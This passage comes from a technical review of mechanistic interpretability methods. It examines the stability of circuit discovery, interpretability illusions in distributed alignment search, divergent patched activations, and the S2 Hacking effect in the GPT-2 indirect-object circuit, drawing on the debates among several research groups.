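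Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance in every model above 70M parameters. Edges that appeared in all five did much worse, recovering about 14% in the 1.4B model. One would expect this if the model has several usable routes and each search keeps a different selection of them.

The heads were more consistent than the edges. In the 1.4B model, 25 heads attended from the final position to the target word, as induction heads do, and all 25 belonged to the core shared by every condition. Two circuit diagrams can therefore differ in most of their edges and still include the same copying heads.

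A finding of no difference means little if the tests can't detect one, so as a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers to follow two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or give a memorised answer. Six of the seven models that learned both rules used different components for them. In these six, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged only the copying, while ablating the MLP blocks after the first layer damaged only the memorised answers.

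The same circuit search and transfer tests detected the difference between the two rules. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their edges and transferred almost perfectly to fresh prompts. Circuits for different rules shared 21%, and the edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The tests can therefore detect a real difference, but this one was unusually clear. A pretrained model might handle rare and common words in ways that differ much less.

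The researchers also found that source-level evaluation, a common way of scoring circuits, can hide how incomplete they are. It keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge, whereas edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges the search selected. If the search selects one of a head's 100 outgoing edges, source-level evaluation keeps the other 99 as well.

In the 1.4B model, the core shared by all five conditions had an accuracy of about 12% at edge level and 97% at source level, a difference of 85 percentage points. The difference was 22 points in the 70M model. These results show that a high source-level score is poor evidence for the particular connections in a circuit diagram. They cover only the shared core, so they don't show that full circuits in other studies have scores inflated by that much.

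### Circuits that were not interchangeable

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached the opposite conclusion about alternative circuits. Mahale kept the model (GPT-2 small) and task (IOI) fixed and varied the researcher's choices, including the discovery method, the type of ablation, the corrupted prompts and the score used to decide the circuit's size. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of its edges.

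Mahale wanted to know whether circuits could support the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. He used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement of which layers were responsible and how many components it had. The statements differed for 73% of pairs. The most common statement described many components, mostly in early layers, and the next most common described a few, mostly in late layers.

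Much of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size. Among circuits of the same size, statements about the layers alone differed for 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits of matching size, so the discovered circuits did carry some information.

Mahale then checked whether pairs of circuits got the same examples right and wrong. They agreed on about 60% of examples, but two circuits can agree often by chance if both are usually right. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

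kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The circuits' kappa was 0.015, and Mahale concludes that they aren't functionally interchangeable.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, partly because they measure different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues relied mainly on average accuracy. They also reported that pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples in the four larger models, but those figures aren't corrected for chance. Their circuits averaged 88% to 96% accuracy, depending on the model. Two circuits that are each right 88% of the time and make unrelated errors will agree on 0.88² + 0.12², or about 79%, of examples. At 96% accuracy, they will agree on 92%. The agreement they found is therefore close to what chance would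 produce, and their circuits might also have a kappa near 0.

The circuits in the two studies also differed in quality. In models above 70M parameters, every circuit in Bayat Makou and colleagues' study kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy on its own band. In Mahale's study, average accuracy rose with circuit size from 51% to 95%, and a third of the circuits had only ten edges. Many of Mahale's circuits were hardly better than guessing, so they weren't rival explanations of how the model does the task.

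They probably entered the comparison because of how Mahale's procedure chose circuit sizes. It chose about half of the circuits using comprehensiveness, a score that measures how much removing the circuit harms the model. Removing ten important edges can do a lot of harm even if those edges can't do the task alone. Mahale's circuits also came from gradient-based methods, which Bayat Makou and colleagues found much less accurate than ACDC at equal circuit size.

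Poor circuits can't be the whole explanation, though, because kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, including those where accuracy was high. Circuits can evidently do a task equally well on average and still fail on different prompts from one another. A clearer test would use Mahale's range of settings, keep only circuits that meet the same accuracy standard, and score each on new kinds of prompts.

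### Unstable estimates and real ambiguity

A search may also return different circuits because it used too few prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* by drawing 100 new datasets at random from the same prompts, allowing repeats, and running the whole circuit search on each. Across three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, pairs of circuits shared 56% of their combined edges on average.

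The overlap was higher, at about 80%, when the researchers paraphrased the prompts or generated new datasets. Resampling the same prompts changed the circuit more than rewording them did, possibly because a resampled dataset repeats some prompts and leaves out about a third, so it contains less variety.

Some of the circuits were also tiny. In one comparison of search settings, the IOI circuits in the chat version of Llama had 3 to 12 edges. Replacing one edge in a seven-edge circuit leaves six shared edges out of eight distinct edges, which lowers the overlap to 75%.

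Part of the instability comes from the model and part from the search. In GPT-2 small, researchers measured the exact effect of every edge for each prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. When they used a faster gradient-based estimate, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. A search that keeps only the edges above a cut-off can return a different circuit when these averages change slightly.

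Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from non-identifiability. More prompts or better estimates could make an unstable search settle on one circuit, but in the toy model, more prompts on which h1 and h2 both output 1 would not show which of them is the right circuit. We would expect instability if several circuits were equally good, but it doesn't prove that they are. The researchers suggest reporting how much circuits overlap under resampling, with 80% as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable.

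A similar check would make failed transfer easier to interpret. Before attributing a failure to the new prompts, a researcher can find circuits on several samples of the old prompts and score each circuit on the other samples. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this within each frequency band, and accuracy on another sample was 99% to 102% of accuracy on the original one. If the circuits fail this test, the researcher can learn little about the new prompts from their failure there. If they pass, the researcher can score all of them on the new prompts. If some succeed there, as the h1 circuit would, the others may have failed because of which circuit the search returned, not because the model does the task differently.

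## Whether a successful subspace patch shows what the network computes

When a result for a whole head fails to transfer, a researcher can look inside the head for a direction that does. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is good at finding directions that change the answer as intended. But because it searches a very large space, it may return a direction that changes the answer through a pathway the model doesn't use in an ordinary run.

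A subspace patch can work even when the model doesn't normally use the patched direction. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion. For a patch along a direction to work, the two prompts must differ along that direction, and changing the activation along it must affect the output. A direction the model uses has both properties, but a learned direction can also get them by combining two unrelated parts. One part is causally disconnected, meaning it differs between the prompts but doesn't affect the output. The other is dormant, meaning it can affect the output but stays nearly constant on normal prompts.

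Their example is a network that copies its input. It takes a number x, sets three hidden units to (x, 0, x), and multiplies them by the output weights (0, 2, 1), so the output is x. The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries x to the output. These are the results of patching from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1:

| Direction patched | Hidden values | Output |
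|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last direction combines the first two units equally. The source and the base differ by 4/√2 along it, so the patch adds 4/√2 × (1, 1, 0)/√2, or (2, 2, 0), to the base. The difference in the first unit, which doesn't affect the output, has raised the second unit to 2, a value it never has in an ordinary run. The output is 5, the same as if the researcher had patched the third unit.

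Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in this example are artificial, because rotating the hidden layer could make (1, 1, 0)/√2 the genuine pathway. They argue that real transformers are different, because a similar rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components, such as an MLP block and the residual stream. Their case against some subspaces therefore assumes that components are meaningful units.

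### An MLP block in the IOI circuit

MLP blocks are a likely place for this illusion. In GPT-2 small, a block projects 3,072 neurons down to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden layer (three quarters) lie in the null space of the output matrix and have no effect on the block's output.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the position of the repeated name in the IOI task, searching the hidden layer of the MLP block in layer 8 at the last token. The block is between the S-Inhibition heads, which send the position signal, and the Name Movers, which use it, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributed little. Each patch came from a sentence with the first two names swapped, so a successful patch should make the model prefer the repeated name. The test sentences used different names, objects, places and templates from the training sentences.

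| Patched at the last token | Drop in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden layer of the MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the Name Movers' queries ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

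A drop of more than 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average. Patching the learned MLP direction removes nearly half of the logit difference, while patching the whole hidden layer slightly increases it. Most of the direction's effect depends on a component of it that can't influence the block's output. That component matters only because its activation differs between the two sentences, which determines how far the patch moves the activation along the rest of the direction. The researchers found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so such a direction can exist without anything the block learned in training.

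The evidence for the residual-stream direction is much stronger. The direction keeps most of its effect after the part that the Name Movers' queries ignore is removed. The S-Inhibition heads write to it. It also closely matches the direction that most strongly shifts the Name Movers' attention between the two names, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. At the last token, earlier layers can reach later ones only through the residual stream, so their signal can't bypass this patch as it can a patch inside an MLP block.

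Makelov and colleagues expect the illusion wherever an unused MLP block lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The block reads the stream, so its neuron activations usually vary with the signal, including in the null space of its output matrix. That matrix can also write in any direction of the stream, so some combination of neurons could change the signal. A search for a subspace can combine a null-space direction that varies with the signal and a direction that could change it.

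The MLP result could also mean that the block contains two real position signals that cancel out, and that the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues think this is less likely, partly because random weights give the same result. Nearly exact cancellation would also have to occur in every block between two communicating components.

### Editing facts in the wrong layer

Model editing faces a similar problem. ROME, a method for changing a fact such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, adds a simple correction to the output matrix W of one MLP block:

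new W = W + abᵀ

This is a rank-one edit. For a hidden activation x, it adds the fixed vector a, multiplied by the dot product b · x, to the block's output. Patching along a single direction also adds a fixed vector multiplied by a number that depends on the activation.

Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that ROME can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. In GPT-2 XL, they approximated ROME's edits with interventions on a single direction, and the two matched closely in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the disconnected part of each direction, the probability of the new answer rose by less than 0.1% of the largest possible rise. An edit can therefore work by opening a dormant pathway, regardless of where the model stores the fact.

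The edit can still achieve its purpose of changing the model, but its success doesn't show that the model stores the fact in the edited layer.

### The reply from the authors of DAS

Wu and colleagues, who include several of the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" and dispute both the test and the experiments.

They first apply the test to the third hidden unit of the copying network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the genuine pathway. The null space of the output weights (0, 2, 1) contains every direction that leaves the output unchanged, including directions that mix the second and third units. The third unit therefore splits into two parts:

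(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

The first part has no effect on the output, since 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the remaining part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. By this calculation, the test rejects the genuine pathway.

But the figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the remaining part shorter than length 1, and the usual formula for patching along a direction requires length 1. After rescaling, the hidden values become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the third unit passes. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but this calculation shows that rescaling removes it.

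The rescaled test doesn't help in this network either, because (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes. The network has only one output, so every direction that affects it leaves a remainder proportional to (0, 2, 1). By contrast, the MLP block in GPT-2 outputs 768 numbers. Makelov and colleagues did rescale the remainder there, so a shorter vector doesn't explain the drop from 46.7% to 13.5%.

Wu and colleagues also make a more general objection, which doesn't depend on the figure of 1.8. A network's activations naturally vary in ways that don't affect later layers, and a genuine representation need not be perpendicular to those variations. Even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept loses some of its effect when they remove the part that doesn't affect the Name Movers' queries, so a disconnected component alone is not enough to reject a direction. Wu and colleagues agree that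 directions like the one in layer 8 are probably common in MLP blocks, but they regard this as an ordinary fact about the geometry of representations.

They also think the MLP direction was too weak to count as a discovery. Patching it flipped at most 4.2% of answers (its IIA), while GPT-2 got 91.6% of the original answers right, and they call this a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that a percentage drop in the logit difference can be misleading. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half, but the model's behaviour hardly changes.

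That example describes a model whose logits for the two answers were nearly equal before the patch. In the IOI experiment, the average logit difference was about 3.5, so a 46.7% drop is a large change. Makelov and colleagues argue that three components with effects of this size would reliably flip the answer. Wu and colleagues' own results also show that a component with a low IIA can still be relevant. When they looked for the position signal in each layer 8 attention head separately, the IIA was about 0% every time, even for heads 8.6 and 8.10, which are S-Inhibition heads. The layer's whole attention output reached about 48%, and the residual stream after it about 69%.

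Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiments on facts is stronger. For each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, Makelov and colleagues learned a direction and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may do no more than produce that pair's answer. Wu and colleagues say a meaningful test would train the direction on many facts and score it on others. The conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) says the effect appears strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger, the lead developer of DAS, coauthored both that version and Wu and colleagues' reply.

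Makelov and colleagues establish that even when a patch has the intended effect on new sentences, the model may not normally use the patched direction. Wu and colleagues establish that a disconnected part is not enough reason to reject a direction. Neither group measured how often a DAS direction with a high IIA depends on a dormant pathway.

### Patched activations that never occur naturally

A dormant pathway can open when a patch creates an activation that the model never produces by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call this divergence and argue that it is common. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1. Patching the second neuron's value from (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. Patching single neurons can therefore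 cause divergence, as patching learned directions can. Grant, Han and colleagues also found divergence in practice with DAS, sparse autoencoders and patches that add the average difference between two classes.

Divergence is harmless for many purposes if it doesn't affect what later layers compute. For example, if later layers use only the sign of a value, changing it from 1 to 3 makes no difference, even if 3 never occurs naturally alongside the other values. Whether divergence matters also depends on the claim. The route the patch takes matters for explaining the model's ordinary behaviour, but it may not matter to a researcher who only wants to control the output.

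In one of their examples of harmful divergence, a network chooses class A whenever any of three hidden units is active. On natural inputs from class A, either the first or the second unit is active. Adding the average difference between the classes to an activation from class B makes the network choose A, as intended, but for one kind of input it does so by activating only the third unit, which is never active on natural inputs.

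Such a patch can also seem harmless in one context and fail in another. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a context value that favours it. With the patch, the network still chooses A when the context value is below 0.75, but chooses C above that. Without the patch, it wouldn't choose C at any context value up to 1. A patch may therefore fail on a new kind of prompt because it created an unnatural activation, even if the model uses the same representation on both kinds of prompt.

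They tried to reduce divergence by adding a penalty to DAS training. For each patch, they averaged natural activations that already had the intended values of the algorithm's variables, and penalised the patched activation for its distance from that average. With a small penalty, divergence fell in a 7-billion-parameter model while the IIA stayed about the same.

In a small synthetic task, Grant and colleagues learned directions on one group of classes and tested them on another. Directions trained only with a version of this penalty worked better on the new classes than directions trained only on behaviour. The amount of divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes. This is some evidence that avoiding divergence could help directions transfer, but the networks were simple classifiers. Grant and colleagues caution that staying closer to natural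 activations reduces the risk of opening a hidden pathway but does not eliminate it.

### Planting hidden pathways

In an ordinary model, researchers can't easily tell which successful patches work through the wrong pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, addressed this by adding hidden pathways to four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so adding them didn't change the models' answers. After a patch, the researchers could switch the pathways off to see how much of the patch's effect came from them.

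They used two tasks, choosing "he" or "she" and choosing a singular or plural verb. On the pronoun task, they trained DAS on models with three kinds of planted pathway that pushed neurons outside their normal range. Depending on the model and the kind of pathway, 81% to 100% of the successful patches got more than half of their effect from the planted pathways. On the verb task, the share was at most about 7% in GPT-2 small but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. DAS often uses an easier artificial route instead of the model's own, though how often depends on the task and the model.

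A patch's distance from natural activations was a poor indicator of whether it depended on a planted pathway. On the pronoun task, successful patches that did so tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can let a small, ordinary-looking change flip the answer, while a genuine patch may need a larger one. This result is compatible with Grant and colleagues' finding that divergence can predict poor transfer, but it means that low divergence doesn't prove a mechanism is genuine.

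Their own detector restricts neurons further along in the network to the values they have in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the patch's effect disappears. In models without planted pathways, it flagged at most 0.8% of successful patches made with standard methods, including DAS.

The test flagged more patches when the researchers barred DAS from using the direction it had originally found and the main directions in which the activations varied. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successful patches on the verb task then depended on later neurons activating outside their normal range. These are only suspected cases, because nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model.

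The detector also caught at most 2.6% of the wrong-route successes when every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination of values was unusual, compared with 80% to 94% when planted pathways pushed neurons outside their normal range. The low rate in ordinary models therefore rules out only some kinds of hidden pathway.

### How a part can have more effect than the whole

In Makelov and colleagues' results, both learned directions have a larger effect than the whole activation that contains them, even though they accept only the one in the residual stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w be the gradient of the output score with respect to the activation. If the network is close to linear over the range of the patch, then

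effect of patching along d ≈ (w · d)(d · Δ)

effect of patching the whole activation ≈ w · Δ

For any complete set of perpendicular directions, the effects of patching each direction separately add up to the effect of patching them all at once. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole set only if the others together move the output the opposite way.

Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Patching the whole activation has an effect of 1. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and patching along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207. Patching along the halfway direction has the largest effect because it moves the activation partly along the second coordinate, where the two prompts don't differ.

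The same sum clarifies the dispute over the copying network. When x changes from 1 to 5, three perpendicular directions have these effects:

| Direction | Effect on the output |
|---|---|
| Third unit, (0, 0, 1) | +4 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | +4 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | −4 |
| Whole hidden layer | +4 |

The last two directions cancel whenever the researcher patches the whole layer. Makelov and colleagues would say only the third unit carries the signal. Wu and colleagues describe the network as computing x − x + x. Both descriptions give the right output for every x, so the choice between them depends on which parts of the network one treats as units.

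How much more effect patching a learned direction has than patching the whole activation depends on the training loss. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the intended answer becomes more probable, so training favours directions that push the output further towards that answer than the source prompt would.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began with the last internal state before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire prompt. In 1,124 combinations of model and task, patching some direction could reliably exceed that effect, and ordinary DAS exceeded it in 1,096 of them. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large as that of replacing the prompt, depending on the model. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the prompt,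 its effect differed from that target by a median of 3%. Most of the excess therefore came from the training objective.

They also patched 18,221 sites in six models with up to about a billion parameters. DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them. Some of this excess came from changes in attention, because a learned direction can make later heads attend more to the patched token. Holding attention at its original values removed 58% of the total excess.

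### A check against the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check for any learned direction:

1. Patch the whole state at the same site, both alone and together with one other part of the sentence at the same layer, and use whichever setting gave the larger effect on the training examples.
2. Divide the direction's effect by the whole-state effect. If the ratio is reliably above 1, don't count the excess as extra evidence about the site.
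3. If the whole state has no reliable positive effect but the direction does, don't treat the direction's success as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the patch with attention frozen. The whole check takes at most five patched runs per pair of prompts. These are some results for Qwen2.5-0.5B on film reviews, where 1 is the effect of replacing the entire prompt. The example review calls a film "sweet" and then says "I cherished it".

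| Site | DAS direction | Whole state | DAS direction with attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| "I" before "cherished", layer 16 | 0.05 | About 0 | 0.01 |
| Last state before the output | 2.98 | 1.00 | 2.98 |

At "sweet", the direction has about the same effect as the whole state. At "cherished", its effect is more than eight times as large, and nearly all of it depends on changes in attention. A map based only on DAS would make "cherished" look more important than "sweet", while the whole-state results suggest the opposite.

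The check measures the size of an effect, so it can't establish whether a direction represents the intended variable. In the IOI results, patching the accepted residual-stream direction lowers the logit difference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole stream. Under the check, we would attribute the extra effect to training, but other evidence suggests that the direction carries the position signal. In the copying network, patching (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the same effect as patching the whole layer, so its ratio is 1 and it would pass the check.

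### Using a subspace to repair a failed transfer

Suppose patching a head changes the answer on task A but not on task B. DAS then finds a direction in the head that changes the answer on both tasks when patched. The direction may carry information that both tasks use, which something else in the head had hidden on task B. DAS may instead have found a direction that activates a dormant pathway.

Comparing a patch of the direction with a patch of the whole head can't distinguish these explanations. In the earlier example of a head with features f and g, patching f alone changed the score on task B, but patching the whole head didn't, because g cancelled the change. Feature f was part of the computation, yet it would fail Tanyel and Ayvaz's check just as an illusory direction would.

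A source prompt that differs from the base in f but not in g can help show whether the direction works only by opening a dormant pathway. If it does, patching the whole head should still do nothing on task B. Otherwise, the patch should change the answer there too. In the test of the MLP block in layer 8, the two sentences differed only in the order of the names, which was the information the direction supposedly carried, but patching the whole hidden layer still didn't reduce the logit difference. This suggests a dormant pathway but isn't conclusive, because backup components or cancellation could also hide a real effect.

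The researcher should also learn the direction on task A and keep it fixed for task B, because relearning it on task B gives DAS another chance to find a dormant pathway. Testing on new names or objects isn't enough, since the disputed MLP direction also worked on those. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that directions often stopped exceeding the whole-state effect when the test sentences had a different construction or template from the training sentences. Changing the prompt's structure is therefore a harder test, and it is closer to the kind of transfer in question.

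A direction that passes is more convincing if the researcher can also identify which components write to it and which read it on both tasks. Makelov and colleagues did this on one task for their residual-stream direction. They recommend searching in the residual stream, but a direction found there may not belong to any single head. Wu and colleagues could use DAS to control the name position through the combined output of the heads in layer 8, but not through any one of them. Repairing a failed transfer may therefore require a unit that spans several heads instead of a smaller unit inside one.

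## Whether a circuit found on one kind of prompt explains another

A researcher needs to know why a circuit failed on new prompts before replacing heads with some other unit. The heads may be unstable units that do different jobs on those prompts. They may instead be stable, while the model solves the new prompts by a different mechanism that sends different signals through them. Or the circuit may still describe the model, and the scoring method may have produced the failure.

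### A circuit that does better than the model

Wang and colleagues describe the IOI circuit as listing the names, dropping the repeated one and returning the other. Nainani and colleagues wrote sentences on which this procedure should fail. They inserted "Mary was happy" into the usual sentence, just before "John gave a drink to". Both names now occur twice, so dropping repeated names leaves no answer. A longer version adds "Mary sat on a bench", making "Mary" the most frequent name. A procedure that drops the most frequent name would wrongly answer "John".

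They ran GPT-2 small and the published circuit on 200 prompts of each kind, and defined faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's.

| Mentions of "Mary" | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| 2 | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| 3 | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

A score above 1 is a failure because a circuit is supposed to reproduce the model's behavior, including its uncertainty. A logit difference of 1.227 corresponds to a 77% chance of choosing "Mary" over "John", and 3.174 to a 96% chance. Repeating "Mary" greatly lowers the model's confidence in the right answer, and nobody could have predicted this from the circuit, because its logit difference hardly changes.

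### How S2 Hacking works

Nainani and colleagues traced the high scores to the knockout procedure and named the effect S2 Hacking, where S2 is the second mention of the subject, here "John". It works as follows:

1. The published circuit specifies the tokens at which each head matters. Its Duplicate Token and Induction heads matter at the second "John", the only repeated name in the original sentences.
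2. To score the circuit, the researcher replaces everything outside it with average values. This removes the paths by which the second "Mary" would reach the same heads.
3. In the full model, Duplicate Token head 3.0 responds about equally to both repeated names. In the isolated circuit, it responds much more strongly to "John".
4. Induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 pass this imbalance on to S-Inhibition head 8.6. In the full model, head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John". In the circuit, it attends more than twice as much to "John".
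5. The S-Inhibition heads turn the Name Movers away from "John", and the circuit answers "Mary".

The knockout thus deletes the competing signal that makes the new sentences hard. This does no harm on the original sentences, which have no such signal because "Mary" occurs only once.

The full model still usually gets the answer right, perhaps because S-Inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to the second "John" even when the whole network is running.

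Nainani and colleagues tested their explanation by restoring the paths from the second "Mary" to the three Duplicate Token heads and the two Previous Token heads. This added 10 edges to the circuit's 110 and lowered its logit difference from 2.722 to 1.621, giving a faithfulness of 0.77. Restoring paths from the first "Mary" changed little. For the sentences with three mentions, they added 20 edges and got a faithfulness of 0.79.

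The new circuits contain all 26 heads and all 110 edges of the original. They also add edges, which lowers the edge overlap to 92% (110 of 120) in one case and 85% (110 of 130) in the other. Building on the old circuit favours a high overlap, but Nainani and colleagues also repeated the path patching on the new prompts. The same Name Mover and S-Inhibition heads had the largest effects, and no new head stood out.

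Both sides of the dispute over units can cite this study. Defenders of heads can point out that the same 26 heads explain most of the behaviour even on sentences where they were expected to fail. Sceptics can reply that the published circuit made badly wrong predictions, and that "S-Inhibition" is a poor label for head 8.6 if it suppresses the right name as readily as the wrong one. The results fit a broader description of head 8.6, in which it suppresses whichever repeated names it attends to. Whether the head counts as stable depends on which description the researcher had in mind before the test.

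The repair is also less complete for two mentions than for three. The old circuit scored 1.285 and the new one scores 0.77, so the gap from the ideal score of 1 shrank only from 0.285 to 0.23. The circuit and the model must still differ in something besides the missing paths.

### What the ablation counts as part of the task

A circuit can score above 100% even on the prompts used to find it. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular tokens but tested it by ablating whole heads. Miller and colleagues matched the description more closely by ablating edges at those tokens, and the median score on ordinary IOI sentences was well over 100%. Scores were lower when they ignored token positions, and when they replaced activations with values from a single corrupted prompt instead of an average.

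The faithfulness score also depends on how a researcher averages over prompts. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives a faithfulness of 2.5 / 2.5, or 1. Computing the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gives (0.75 + 2) / 2, or 1.375. Miller and colleagues found that the second method gave substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit. On some prompts the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the model's logit difference, which can happen when the model's difference is close to zero.

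Nainani and colleagues used the same method throughout, so these choices can't explain why the score rose from 0.895 to 2.586. But they make a score of 1.2 on new prompts hard to interpret unless the same test was also run on the old prompts.

The choice of ablation also affects which parts a circuit needs. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer, compiled from a hand-written program, that reports what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only token positions. Replacing the edge's value with the one from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same in both prompts, so the edge seems unnecessary. Setting the value to zero removes the position information, so the edge becomes essential.

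An earlier benchmark included this edge in the correct circuit, so three search methods scored lower for missing it. Those methods used, or approximated, values from other prompts. When Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit to match, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

If such a constant signal changes on a new kind of prompt, a circuit that leaves out the signal's source may fail on those prompts, even though every head in the circuit works as before.

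### Heads that do different work at different tokens

Most automatic searches treat a head as a single node wherever it acts in the sentence. They add up each edge's estimated effects across all tokens and keep the edges with the largest totals. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) points out that an edge with an effect of +100 at one token and −100 at another gets a total of 0, so the search would discard it despite its large effect at both tokens.

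When the edges of GPT-2 small were ranked on IOI with and without this cancellation, the top 1% of edges differed by 17.1%, compared with 3.9% for lists made by the same method from different subsets of the data. Adding up effects across tokens can also rank an edge with a small effect at every token above one with a large effect at a single token.

Their own method gives each head a separate node at each token and also scores the edges between tokens. Because sentences differ in length, a "schema" first divides every prompt into labelled spans, such as the first mention of each name, the action and the final "to". A language model can write the schema. When it was also given data on which tokens most influenced the model under study, its schemas led to circuits about as faithful as those based on human-written schemas.

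On a task where the model must give a year later than a given one, these circuits matched the faithfulness of ordinary circuits with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Some heads that look unstable may therefore perform several functions, each at a different position in the sentence.

But a position-specific circuit is also harder to apply to other prompts. A schema requires the same spans in the same order, so Haklay and colleagues had to build separate IOI circuits for sentences that mention "Mary" first and those that mention "John" first. The circuit in S2 Hacking was position-specific too. It had no entry for a second "Mary", so the knockout was done as if nothing important happened there.

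Rai and colleagues ran an experiment that partly tests this. One of their IOI variants adds "Mary was talking on the phone", which repeats "Mary" just as Nainani and colleagues' sentences do. Their search keeps or removes each edge at all tokens at once. In GPT-2, the circuit found on ordinary sentences scored 0.61 on this variant, close to the 0.56 of the circuit found on the variant itself. No score was above 1. The two studies also differ in how they found and scored their circuits, so this result supports the explanation of S2 Hacking but doesn't settle it.

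### Results from 136 pairs of variants

Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the difficulty, the wording or the kind of word involved. For each variant, they ran a gradient-based search on 600 prompts, kept the top 5% of edges as the circuit, and tested it on 200 more prompts. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer to another variant if it scored lower than that variant's own circuit by more than resampling the test prompts could explain. That threshold was usually about 0.06.

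| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Items in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

About three quarters of the pairs come from the task with items in boxes, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Circuits for repeated sequences transferred every time in all three models.

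The largest drop that Rai and colleagues highlight is in Qwen2.5-7B, when the question moves from the first item in a list of eight to the last. The first item's circuit scores 0.80 on questions about the first item, 0.68 on questions about the seventh and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A mechanism that weakened steadily with distance would not produce such a sudden drop at the end of the list, so the model may handle the last item differently. Rai and colleagues describe the drop as a fall from 0.93 to 0.27, but their full results show that 0.93 is the score of the eighth item's circuit on questions about the eighth item.

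In the other direction, the eighth item's circuit scores 1.22 on questions about the first. Rai and colleagues count this as a successful transfer because their rule rejects only scores that are too low. The circuit for lists of eight items scores 1.98 on lists of two, where the shorter lists' own circuit scores 1.11. Both transfers fail by the standard that Nainani and colleagues applied to IOI, so the count of 43 successful pairs is probably too high.

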